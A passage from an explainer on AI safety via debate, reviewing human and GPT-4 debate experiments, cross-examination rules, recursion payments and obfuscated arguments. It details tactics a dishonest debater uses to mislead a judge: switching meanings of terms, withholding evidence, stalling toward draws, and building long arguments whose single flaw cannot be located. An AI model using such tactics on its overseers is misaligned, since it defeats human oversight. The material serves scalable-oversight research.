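Suppose a debater wants to prove a false conclusion, Y. They argue that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two meanings. Under the first, X is true but does not imply Y, and under the second, X implies Y but is false. The debater uses the first meaning when the opponent disputes X and the second when the opponent disputes the step from X to Y. Each defence works on its own, but neither meaning supports the whole argument.

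This happened in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water that something pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. An iceberg with 100 grams of ice has to displace 100 cubic centimetres of water to float. If the ice displaces 75 of these at first and the air displaces 25, then once the air has escaped and water has filled the gap, the ice sinks until it displaces all 100 by itself.

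| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before the air escapes | Afterwards | Does it increase? | Would an increase raise the water level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water displaced by the ice alone | 75 cm³ | 100 cm³ | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Water displaced by the ice and the air | 100 cm³ | 100 cm³ | No | Yes |

If the honest debater said that the displacement had not increased, the dishonest debater could claim to have meant the ice alone. If the honest debater said that the water would not spill over, the dishonest debater could switch to the ice and air together. The dishonest argument fails under either meaning, but at a different step for each. Settling on one meaning would have lost the debate, so the dishonest debater had a strong incentive not to.

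If a term has only two meanings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent intends. But "displacement" could also refer to air instead of water, and "weight" has more than one meaning. Debaters had 250 characters to make an argument, and explaining every term could take more text than the judge had time to read. Honest debaters sometimes pointed out that their opponent had used a phrase differently earlier, but this didn't work reliably. Judges couldn't simply rule against whoever was ambiguous, because honest debaters also had to be brief, which could make them ambiguous too.

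Barnes and colleagues expected the problem to get much worse with less familiar concepts. Their main remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent, one that doesn't yet know which meaning would be useful.

### One reply or none

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used stories instead of physics. They hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, and argue for a right or wrong answer to a question about each one. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus of 10 cents whenever a judge chose a right answer they had defended, and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers were harder to defend.

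The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story. For some questions they saw only the story, for others they also saw the writers' quotations, and for the rest they saw the story, quotations and arguments. About half of the questions had wrong answers that met both of the researchers' tests for being tempting. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone. Quotations raised this to 73.3%, but adding the arguments lowered it slightly, to 71.7%.

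The writers did not see each other's arguments, so the setup was closer to double consultancy than to debate. Some judges stopped trusting any of the arguments. Of the 91 who answered a survey, 21 said they ignored the arguments from the start or gave up on them partway through.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added one reply to each argument. They tried out 32 judges, kept the better half, and gave them up to five minutes per decision. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone, 72.8% when they also saw the opening arguments, and 72.2% after reading the replies. The differences were too small to rule out chance. Arguments also made no clear difference when the researchers changed the bonuses so that judges were better off abstaining unless they were at least 75%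 sure.

The researchers told the writers to respond to the opposing argument, and in a sample they checked, 85% of the replies defending wrong answers clearly did. Evasion therefore does not seem to have been the main problem here. Writers defending wrong answers took facts out of context or lied, while those defending right answers mostly pointed to evidence in the story.

In one debate, the debaters argued over the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some people. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was delivering them to bounty hunters. The debater defending the right answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The opponent called this argument "deceptive" for leaving out the masters' bad intentions, and said that context made it likely that the masters were bounty hunters. The debate ended there, so nobody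 could ask what context the opponent meant.

On some questions about interpretation, such as the mood of a story, both answers were partly defensible, so the writer with the worse answer may have had nothing to concede.

### Debaters who had to keep answering

In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran longer debates with more skilled debaters. Their 19 participants took turns debating and judging. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and most of the others were members of the research team. The questions came from the same collection of stories, but this time the judge never saw the story. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the judge knew were word for word. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, could ask questions, and decided whether to continue.

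A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer. A probability of 100% scored 0, 50% scored −1 and 1% scored about −6.6. Raising that probability from 1% to 2% was worth a full point, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, so even a debater who was almost certain to lose had a good reason to keep the judge slightly unsure.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. They also needed fewer rounds in debates, 2.7 on average instead of 4.0. If the two formats were equally good, a difference in accuracy this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the consultancies started months after the debates and some participants had changed by then.

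In the published transcripts, losing debaters did much the same things as those at OpenAI. One question was why a character named Starre could claim an asteroid. The honest debater quoted her saying that small asteroids belong by law to whoever is on them. The other debater, who had to argue that her grandfather had bought it for her, said first that the asteroid's size was irrelevant and then, in the next round, that Starre was lying to avoid a marriage. The judge asked for evidence of both the lie and the purchase, and got quotations that showed neither. The judge's probability for the right answer rose from 85% after the first round to 91% after the second and 99% at the end, so the denials seem to have hurt the debater who made them.

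Another debate was about why a Russian spy called Pashkov had sold weapons to two Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, but after one round the judge gave a 70% probability to the wrong answer, that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The dishonest debater questioned whether part of the evidence was relevant and kept quoting Pashkov's talk with the Cubans, but never disputed the passage about the invoice. The judge noticed this, in effect treated it as a concession, and finished at 99% for the right answer.

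Michael and colleagues also ran a consultancy on the Pashkov question. The consultant defended the wrong answer for eleven turns and never mentioned that Pashkov had planted the invoice. The judge suspected that some evidence was missing, but still chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

Persistent questioning sometimes made up for the lack of an opponent. One consultant claimed that people in a story became "changelings" mainly to gain superhuman powers, when the right answer was that changelings provided efficient labour and got shorter prison sentences. The judge noticed a gap between two quotations and asked the consultant to fill it. The consultant supplied all the missing words except a short phrase. When the judge insisted, the consultant revealed the phrase, which was that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling. The consultant then said they had admitted the labour and sentencing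 benefits all along, but that these were secondary. After nine turns, the judge gave the right answer a 90% probability. Michael and colleagues chose this transcript as an example and say that such successes were unusual.

Some debaters gave up without conceding. One had almost no evidence for their answer and used their second turn to suggest that the judge vote for them because it would make them happy. Michael and colleagues warn that their dishonest debaters may have given up too easily or missed better strategies, in which case the 84% partly reflects weak opposition.

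They also tested GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, as a debater. Its instructions allowed it to concede smaller claims but never its answer. Human judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies, which is not a clear difference. GPT-4 repeated itself much more than people did. About 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. When two copies debated the Pashkov question, both kept quoting the same sentence until the judge called the debate "circular" and stopped. These results show how a 2023 model debated when prompted and are weak evidence about current models.

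### When admitting a mistake loses the debate

The 2018 proposal requires judges to vote against anyone caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues did not adopt this rule, because honest debaters can misread a story. Judges usually punished obvious lies anyway, which made it risky for an honest debater to admit a mistake.

In a debate about a story called "Jupiter's Joke", the honest debater, who was defending the right answer, said that some emeralds were already on Jupiter. The opponent quoted a passage showing that they had been on Mars. The honest debater agreed, said they had read the story too quickly, and explained why it made little difference to the answer. The judge called this the second time that debater had told a "flat-out lie" and gave the wrong answer a 90% probability. The judge also thought that neither side had explained the joke in the title, so the admission may not have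 been the only reason for the result. But an honest debater who saw this verdict might well avoid admitting the next mistake.

In another debate, the debater arguing for the right answer lied about the story, which worked no better. The opponent exposed the lie, and the judge ended up 99% sure of the wrong answer.

Judges chose the wrong answer in about two dozen debates. Michael and colleagues looked for the causes and could give one debate several. The most relevant ones were:

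| What went wrong | Share of debates with a wrong verdict |
|---|---|
| The honest debater left out important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
| The dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition of the judge's | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% |
| The honest debater did not respond to the other side | 21% |
| The judge stopped right after switching answers | 8% |

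A concession would have been most useful in the 38% of cases where the honest debater had made a clear argument and the judge missed it. It would have helped less where the honest debater never raised the important evidence, because the dishonest debater had no objection to concede to. Other errors occurred because judges stopped early, and Michael and colleagues think requiring an extra round would easily reduce these. The numbers are small, so one debate more or less changes a percentage by about four points.

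### Why did the longer debates go better?

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why their judges benefited from debate when those in the 2022 experiments did not. The debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always had to expect another round in which the opponent could expose it. Judges could ask for missing evidence, and they had to rely on the debaters, whereas judges in the earlier experiments could skim the story themselves. Most of the debaters had competitive debating experience, while the writers in the earlier experiments were hired for their writing. These conditions all changed at once, so the results can't show which mattered most.

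Early trials with human debaters give some support for involving the judge. Without a judge asking questions, debaters weren't sure whether they had refuted a point, and an opponent could draw them into arguing about it again. Honest debaters also tended to agree to end the debate too soon because they overestimated how clear their case was.

The amount of quoted evidence does not explain why debate beat consultancy. Consultants quoted slightly more new text per round than the two debaters together, and revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates. But a dishonest consultant could choose all the quotes the judge saw.

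The two groups also measured different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped judges who already had the story and some quotations. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy but not with double consultancy, so their result doesn't show how much the debaters' replies to each other contributed. The 2022 experiment with replies comes closer to testing that, and it found no benefit from a single reply.

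The 2023 debates are harder to compare with those at OpenAI. A quotation can often settle a disagreement about a story, as it did with Starre's asteroid, but no passage settles what "displacement" means. The OpenAI team had also tried questions about texts, and moved to physics partly because it wanted concepts that would confuse the judge. It also set a higher standard. The 84% accuracy in 2023 would have missed OpenAI's 90% target, although the better half of the 2023 judges reached at least 90%. Michael (*Empirical Progress on Debate*, 2024) called the 2023 result evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models argue well enough, but acknowledged that it covered only one kind of task.

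The judges in 2023 also had no opinion about the stories beforehand. Later studies have included people who did. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged 70.1% of claims correctly after debates and 60.0% after consultancies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) extends the comparison to group deliberation.

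## Can rules force a debater to answer, commit or concede?

OpenAI's free-text debates did not require a losing debater to answer a question or stand by an earlier statement. Rules requiring this had long existed in philosophy and debating competitions, but someone has to decide when they apply.

### Older rules of disputation

In 1970, the philosopher Charles Hamblin described formal dialogues in which each speaker has a *commitment store*, a list of the statements the speaker has to stand by. Making a statement adds it to the list, and saying "no commitment" removes it. If the list contains both a statement and its opposite, the other speaker can demand that one be removed. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) gives the example of someone who says they never answer questions. After agreeing that this was an answer to a question, they have to weaken their claim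 to "Well, sometimes."

Applying Hamblin's rule doesn't require judging who is right, because the rule only compares entries on a list. But Walton (1993) points out in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* that a player in one of Hamblin's games could keep the list empty by answering "no commitment" to every question. Walton's own games add a hidden list of things a player is committed to without having said so. If the player denies one of these, it moves to the open list, where the opponent can use it as a premise. With people, though, the hidden list is usually a guess based on what they say and do elsewhere.

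Walton and Krabbe wanted to stop people from admitting a premise, waiting for the conclusion and then doubting the premise again. They did not want to forbid retraction altogether, because someone who never changes their mind is not arguing reasonably. Krabbe suggests making retraction "just a bit costly". Suppose Peter predicts good skating weather because John told him the almanac says so. If Olga questions the almanac and Peter gives it up, he loses the whole argument, including what John said, and needs a new one. Walton and Krabbe also let a loose conversation switch to stricter rules for part of the dispute, somewhat like recursion in AI debate.

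The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst came closer to a duty to concede. Their theory, *pragma-dialectics*, describes how two people should settle a disagreement by argument. A speaker who fails to defend a standpoint has to retract it, and if the defence succeeds, the other speaker has to give up their doubts. But there is no referee, so both speakers have to agree that the defence has failed, and a debater rewarded only for winning will not agree. Walton treats debate as a different activity from this kind of discussion because each side in a debate is trying to persuade a third party.

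Even a proven contradiction may not settle who is right, because the debater may have been wrong the first time. *The Reasonableness Of Retracting A Standpoint In A Political Interview* (2010) holds that a fair accusation of inconsistency must leave the accused free to keep their standpoint.

In American policy debate, a school and university competition, judges by convention treat an unanswered argument as granted, so nobody has to admit anything. But a team may leave an argument unanswered because it ran out of time. Many debaters speak at around 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former competitor. In the high-school format, one speaker has five minutes to answer 13 minutes of opposing speeches, which at that speed means answering 3,900 words with 1,500. Any argument the speaker doesn't reach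 counts as granted, even if it is false.

### Cede or challenge

OpenAI's structured rules did not require anyone to concede. A debater could deny any objection, but the whole debate might then depend on that denial. The rules that Barnes and colleagues published in early 2020 work as follows:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. At the same time, each writes an argument made up of two to four smaller claims. The whole argument, including the position it supports, has to fit into 250 characters.
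2. Each debater then objects to the other's argument. An objection can target one of the smaller claims or the way they fit together. Each debater has another 250 characters for all its objections.
3. The debaters decide whether to cede or challenge each objection to their own argument. Ceding an objection adds it to the argument as a correction.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, which starts again at step 1.
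5. The debate ends when there are no challenged objections left or it reaches a fixed number of rounds. The judge decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the whole debate.

A debater who has made a small mistake can concede it and continue with a corrected argument. Challenging a correct objection is riskier, because that dispute may decide the debate. In the 2023 debate about "Jupiter's Joke", the honest debater admitted a mistake about some emeralds and lost. OpenAI's rules would have let that debater concede the point, but the verdict might still have been the same, because judges under those rules are also supposed to vote against anyone they catch lying, and that judge took the mistake for a lie.

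A debater defending a wrong answer has a harder choice. If it concedes an objection to a claim its argument depends on, that argument now includes an objection that refutes it. If it challenges the objection, the next round may be about that claim alone.

In the last round, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. The judge may look at earlier rounds to understand what the words mean, but isn't supposed to weigh the whole debate. The judge assumes that one of the debaters is completely honest, and so treats anything both accept as true.

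Barnes told Filan that a single transcript should not necessarily convince its reader. The reader has to assume that unchallenged answers were correct, because an opponent who wanted to win would have challenged a false one. Policy debate treats unchallenged claims in much the same way. The assumption is reasonable only if the opponent could have found the flaw in a false answer.

The rules left open who chooses the objection in step 4. The team let the dishonest debater choose, to avoid making the test too easy. In a clear-cut dispute, it should not matter who chooses, because an honest debater that raises only correct objections and challenges only false ones is on the right side of every objection its opponent could choose.

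### How many primes are there up to 20?

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims there are 9 primes up to 20. The honest debater objects that there are 8: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19.

To reach a total of 9, the dishonest debater claims there are 5 primes up to 10 and 4 between 11 and 20. The second number is correct, so the honest debater objects to the first and says there are only 4 primes up to 10. The dishonest debater challenges this count, which becomes the subject of the next round.

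The dishonest debater now has to find 5 primes up to 10. It can truthfully count 3 primes up to 5, so it claims there are 2 more "between 5 and 10", which could include or exclude 5.

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in that range | Are there 2? | Can you add them to the 3 primes up to 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 and at most 10 | 7 | No | Yes |
| At least 5 and at most 10 | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because you would count 5 twice |

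If the honest debater says 7 is the only prime in the range, the dishonest one can say it was counting 5 as well. If the honest debater says the argument counts 5 twice, the dishonest one can say it meant only the numbers above 5.

So before objecting, the honest debater questions a copy of its opponent, saved when the opponent wrote the phrase. It asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy defines it as more than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then objects that this range contains only one prime, and the judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected to the addition instead.

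In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe later rule changes, made by December 2020. A debater's smaller claims can all be true but suggest a false conclusion, as when the dishonest debater counts 5 twice. So they added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can make this question the subject of the next round. They also had debaters argue over which answer to a question is better instead of whether a claim is true, because it is hard to say whether a sentence like "The King of France is bald" is true when France has no king.

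### Questioning a saved copy

People have long used questions to make a speaker commit to a position. Caminada's *On the formalization Socratic dialogue* gives the examples of Socrates, critical interviews and the cross-examination of witnesses in court. A human witness can often see where the questions are leading and adjust their answers. A saved copy of an AI debater has no information about the debate after the point when it was saved, so it has no basis for choosing the answer that would help.

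Barnes told Filan that the idea came from an earlier plan. Barnes had wanted debaters to write down every claim they might need before the debate began, but this failed because they could not prepare for every question a hostile opponent might ask. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on something similar in complexity theory. Voss suggested questioning an earlier version of the debater that did not know what had happened since.

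Under the 2020 rules, a debater can ask the copy the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If the copy tries to stay vague by giving each of two meanings half the time, the chance that all ten answers agree is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. The honest debater will therefore almost certainly have a contradiction to show. If the copy nearly always gives the same answer, the honest debater knows which part of the argument to attack.

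The copy can also refuse to answer, or say that neither meaning is quite right. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could rephrase the question and, if that failed, show the judge that the copy was evading. A debater who will not say whether a claim is true should not be able to rely on it later. But Barnes and colleagues thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still get around the rule.

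### Committing to an argument too long to write down

Cross-examination also expands the class of problems debate can solve in theory, from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of questions where a "yes" has a proof that can be checked in exponential time, though the proof may be exponentially long.

Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with 2ⁿ steps, and the computer's memory holds far more than the judge can read. The dishonest debater says the memory starts in state A, reaches state B halfway through and ends in state C. If C is wrong, at least one half of the computation contains an error. The honest debater wants to pick a half with an error, as in the game with eight numbers.

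However, the dishonest debater can only describe B roughly, and many exact states fit the description. In the first round, the honest debater can ask about a single bit where the state that really follows from A differs from the state that would lead to C. The answer shows which half to dispute. After another split or two, the start and end of the disputed stretch are vague as well. Some versions of the middle state fit the start and others fit the end, but none fits both. Finding out which half is wrong could then take an enormous number of questions.

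Cross-examination avoids this by letting the honest debater ask a copy of its opponent, saved at the beginning, about any bit at any step. The copy has no information about which half the debaters are arguing about. If it usually gives the same answer to the same question, this works as if the dishonest debater had written out all 2ⁿ states in advance. The honest debater can then trace the error to a single step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits at the last moment, the honest debater can ask the saved copy about it several times and show the judge the contradiction.

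As with the PSPACE theorem, this works without any concession but assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The honest debater also has to know how the copy will answer. Barnes and colleagues assume it does because both debaters are copies of one model. A commenter objected that two copies could know different things if each spent its effort on its own side. The reply was that the debaters might share their internal calculations as well as their training.

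Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the term cross-examination for their logic-gate protocol, which needs no saved copy. They apply the protocol to the judge's reasoning as well. One debater writes out every step from the transcript to the verdict, and the judge checks only the step that the other debater disputes. A written record commits a debater as firmly as a saved copy does, but only if the record is short enough to write.

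### Cross-examining people

The OpenAI team could not save copies of its human debaters, so it looked for rules that would have a similar effect. In the first version, a debater who got an unexpected answer in cross-examination could take the debate back to the relevant round. The opponent confirmed what they had meant, and the debate continued from there. A losing debater could abuse this by going back repeatedly, so the rule relied on good faith.

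The second version used teams of two. Suppose Alice thinks Bob has changed his meaning to suit the argument. Bob's partner, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, answers the same question as Bob. Alice's partner then sees both answers and tries to guess which came from Bob's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team, since it suggests that Bob's answer depended on the later part of the debate.

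The team had not tried this version when it published the rules, and commenters soon found a problem. A blind guess is right half the time, so if a wrong guess loses the debate, a debater with a 10% chance of winning can raise it to 50% by challenging an honest answer.

The version Barnes and Christiano describe in December removes the guessing. The partner sees the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the questions about that statement. This gives debaters a reason to leave their partners clear notes about what they mean.

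### Paying to choose the next question

Barnes told Filan that a judge who chose what to debate next would be guessing. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a judge who doesn't understand the physics can't tell which mistake to look into, but the debaters know which one is real.

One way to use the debaters' knowledge is to let both suggest where to go next and pick one suggestion at random. But a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question when its suggestion is picked, so that the debate never reaches anything the judge can understand. Barnes and Christiano therefore added *recursion payments*. After each round, the debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose the next question. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, it chooses the question, and if both will, one of them is picked at random to choose.

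Suppose a debater earns 100 points for a win and none for a loss, and loses 5 points for each choice it makes. An honest debater who needs three choices to expose an error finishes with 85 points. A dishonest debater can make choices too, but if its opponent has made no mistake, it has no error to expose, so it loses the debate and still has 5 points deducted for each choice.

The deduction for each choice has to be large enough to prevent stalling. Barnes was as worried about dishonest debaters forcing a draw as about them winning, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless. If a draw is worth 50 points and each choice loses a debater 5, a losing debater gains by stalling if it can reach the time limit in fewer than ten choices. But a large deduction can also stop the honest debater. At 30 points per choice, a debater who needs four choices to expose an error would lose 120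 points, more than the win is worth. Demski's penalty could silence honest debaters in much the same way.

### What does it mean when a debater cedes?

Under the 2020 rules, the judge should assume that each objection was probably valid if the debaters ceded all of them before the last permitted round. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection that has more than a 10% chance of success, even one it knows is false.

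Suppose the honest debater is 90% likely to win, and the dishonest debater then raises a false objection that would succeed 20% of the time. If the honest debater challenges the objection, the rest of the debate is about that objection, and its chance of winning falls to 80%. If it cedes the point and the objection does little damage to its case, its chance might still be 85%. So it should cede, even though the objection is false.

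If the judge then treats the objection as probably valid, ceding may do more damage. If it lowers the honest debater's chance to 70%, for example, the honest debater should challenge after all. What a judge should conclude from a ceded objection depends on when debaters cede, which depends on what they expect the judge to conclude. The team had not worked out how to resolve this. A debater may therefore cede because a point is lost or because arguing about it isn't worth the risk, and the judge cannot easily tell which.

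The researchers had other doubts about training AI systems under these rules. Cross-examination requires a debater to give the same answers as its copies, but a dishonest debater does not want its opponent, which is also a copy, to predict those answers. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where a team loses if its members choose differently. If both members of one team can work out that they should choose rock, their opponents can work it out too and choose paper. The researchers thought that cross-examination had no equilibrium, which might make training unstable.

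The judge's assumption that one debater is perfectly honest could also fail early in training, when both might be lying. The rules might then not reliably reward either debater for lying less. A commenter suggested that judges would usually catch the worse liar first, but also expected a debater trapped on one point to start arguing that the point was irrelevant.

In August 2020, Barnes asked for volunteers to try to beat the rules, and considered offering prizes for dishonest wins. The following year, Barnes told Filan that the team believed its rule changes had fixed the problems with ambiguity and with debates that did not focus on the right point. The team's reports give no accuracy figures to support this. According to the reports, an honest debater still often could not find the flaw in a long argument.

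More recently, *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes all current debate protocols, including cross-examination, as insufficient in some way. It lists combining cross-examination with newer protocols as an open problem.

### Borrowing the rules of policy debate

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (May 2026) proposes borrowing rules from policy debate. It responds to a recent project in which, according to the post, AI critics learned to save their best objection for the last turn. In policy debate, speakers must introduce their arguments in the first four speeches, each of which is followed by cross-examination. In the last four, they can only continue with arguments already made, and the judge ignores anything new.

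This rule would stop a debater from winning with an objection nobody can answer. But it could also silence an honest debater who finds a flaw late, and judges would have to decide what counts as new. The author reported no experiment but suggested comparing the proposal with a simpler protocol. They later pointed to DebaterHub, a project that uses the structure of policy debate with AI, and said it had produced some positive results, but gave no figures.

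Two researchers with competitive debating experience were doubtful. David Africa, a former champion, thought human competitions were better at showing how debate goes wrong. For example, debaters learn to speak very fast or misuse phrases like "structural reasons" because judges reward it. Africa also warned that giving the two sides different roles could make self-play training less effective and harder to analyse.

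Ethan Elasky objected that policy debaters have to set out their whole case in the opening speeches, which rules out arguments too long to write down. Barnes had raised the same objection in 2020, when a commenter suggested that both debaters first write out complete arguments and then quote from each other's. Barnes agreed that this would work and thought early AI debates might look much like it, but said it would limit debate to *MA*, the class of problems where a judge checks one written proof and may use random numbers.

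Elasky thought recursion payments could deal with last-minute objections, because a debater could make such a payment to get another round and answer them. In free-text debates, Elasky would allow a new argument only if it responded to something new. Elasky also considered letting debaters concede in the recent project's format, where one AI proposes an answer and another criticises it, but said this would not make sense without some reward for conceding.

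## What if the honest debater cannot find the flaw?

The OpenAI team designed its rules for an honest debater who knows which of its opponent's claims is wrong. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often keep the honest one from knowing which claim is wrong by giving a long argument for a false answer. Both debaters know the answer is false, so they know the argument contains an error, but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano called this an *obfuscated argument* and had no fix for it.

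Programmers face a similar problem when they review each other's code. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a change to a program that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't be sure where they are, and the person who wrote it probably doesn't know either.

If nobody can find the error, the dishonest debater has nothing specific to concede, but the honest debater, to be truthful, has to concede that any single step is probably right.

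### Four statements, one of them false

Barnes and Christiano show how to build such an argument in formal logic. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim, F. It picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. It then argues for F in two steps:

- A
- A ⇒ F

The arrow means "implies". In logic, "X ⇒ Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. If A is true, the second step is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first step is false and the second is true. Either way, exactly one step is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

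The dishonest debater can then split each step again, using a new statement B to defend A and another, C, to defend A ⇒ F. That makes four statements:

1. B ⇒ A
2. (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
3. C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
4. (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The first two together prove A, and the last two together prove A ⇒ F. All four would prove F, so they can't all be true.

| A | B | C | The false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | 3 |
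| True | Either | False | 4 |
| False | True | Either | 1 |
| False | False | Either | 2 |

For example, if A is false and B is true, then statement 1, "B ⇒ A", is false. Statement 2 is true because an implication with a false premise is true. A ⇒ F is true for the same reason, which makes statements 3 and 4 true whatever C is. If the debaters consider A, B and C independent and each 50% likely to be true, each of the four statements has a 25% chance of being the false one.

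The debater can keep splitting statements this way. Each true statement splits into two true ones, and the false statement splits into one true and one false, so there is still only one false statement at the end.

| Levels of splitting | Statements | Chance that a given statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 32 | about 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 0.0001% |

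With ten levels, an honest debater who guesses which half to dispute in each round will reach the false statement about once in 1,024 debates. In the others, the judge checks a statement that turns out to be true. The dishonest debater only has to make up one new statement per round, while the honest debater might have to check more than a thousand to find the error. In the eight-number game, the honest debater could add up each half and see which total was wrong.

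Cross-examination doesn't help either. A saved copy of the dishonest debater can answer every question consistently without revealing the error, because it can't identify the error itself.

### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano also give an example about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes that nobody has published. Some tests can show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors. The debaters are asked whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors, and the honest debater says it does, because one of these tests shows that it is composite. The debater's proof that the test works has two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

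The dishonest debater says RSA-2048 has no prime factors. It picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. It chooses X so that, as far as the debaters know, the two claims are equally likely to be false. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false, but if it could reliably tell which, it could factor RSA-2048. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a version in which the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no prime factor, which is true of nearly all of them. If the honest debater disputes a range, its opponent divides that range again in the same way.

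The dishonest debater can also copy the honest debater's complaint. It can say that the proof about the test must contain a mistake somewhere, although it can't say where.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence for the proof, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would be little evidence that none exists. Barnes told Filan that the proof would also be fairly short, and that the two arguments look so different that judges could learn to reject the dishonest kind. Mistakes in proofs can be hard to find, though, and mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

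### Why an honest argument can look the same

The physics questions worried Barnes and Christiano more. To build an obfuscated argument about physics, the dishonest debater looks for a smaller claim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and anyone who wrongly accepted it should be able to use it to support the wrong answer. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of these points in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that the wrong answer is easy to support.

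Barnes and Christiano wrote arguments like this about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, the same method of writing them worked for every physics question they had been studying. They could see no way to find the flaw in such an argument except to look at every claim.

They also wrote parts of two honest arguments for comparison. Each had at least 20 claims and was still far from complete. For some claims, the judge had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect of a judge.

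The judge sees much the same thing whichever side is lying. One debater presents a complicated argument and says errors are unlikely enough for the judge to trust it, while the other says it probably contains an error but can't find it. Checking a random step rarely shows which side is lying, because nearly every step of an obfuscated argument is correct.

Small differences in confidence about each step add up over a long argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and errors in different steps are independent. If each step is 99.99% likely to be right, the whole argument has about a 90% chance of being right. If each is 99.9% likely, the chance falls to about 37%. The judge would have to tell 99.99% from 99.9% to decide whether to trust the argument.

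Better scoring only partly helps. If the debater who gave the actual outcome a higher probability wins, one who claims to be 99.99% sure will beat one who honestly says 98% in 98% of cases. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored probabilities with a rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes, so that the honest estimate does best on average. But when a step has only a 0.1% chance of being false, the dishonest debater is penalised in only about one debate in a thousand.

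A rule that long arguments lose would stop obfuscation, but it would also punish honest experts. An expert often reaches an answer quickly using concepts and instincts learned from experience. To convince a layperson, the expert has to justify those shortcuts or do without them, and either can make the argument much longer. So judges can't reject an argument just because the debater reached its answer another way.

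Even an honest debater who knows all the facts can be at a disadvantage. Kovařík and Carey give the example of a claim that is true only if a list of facts all hold. The debater defending it has to reveal all of them, while its opponent only has to avoid mentioning them.

An obfuscated argument can force a draw, as Buhl and colleagues point out, so the dishonest debater doesn't need to convince the judge that its own argument is right. Barnes feared such a draw as much as a dishonest win.

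### What debaters with limited computing power can show

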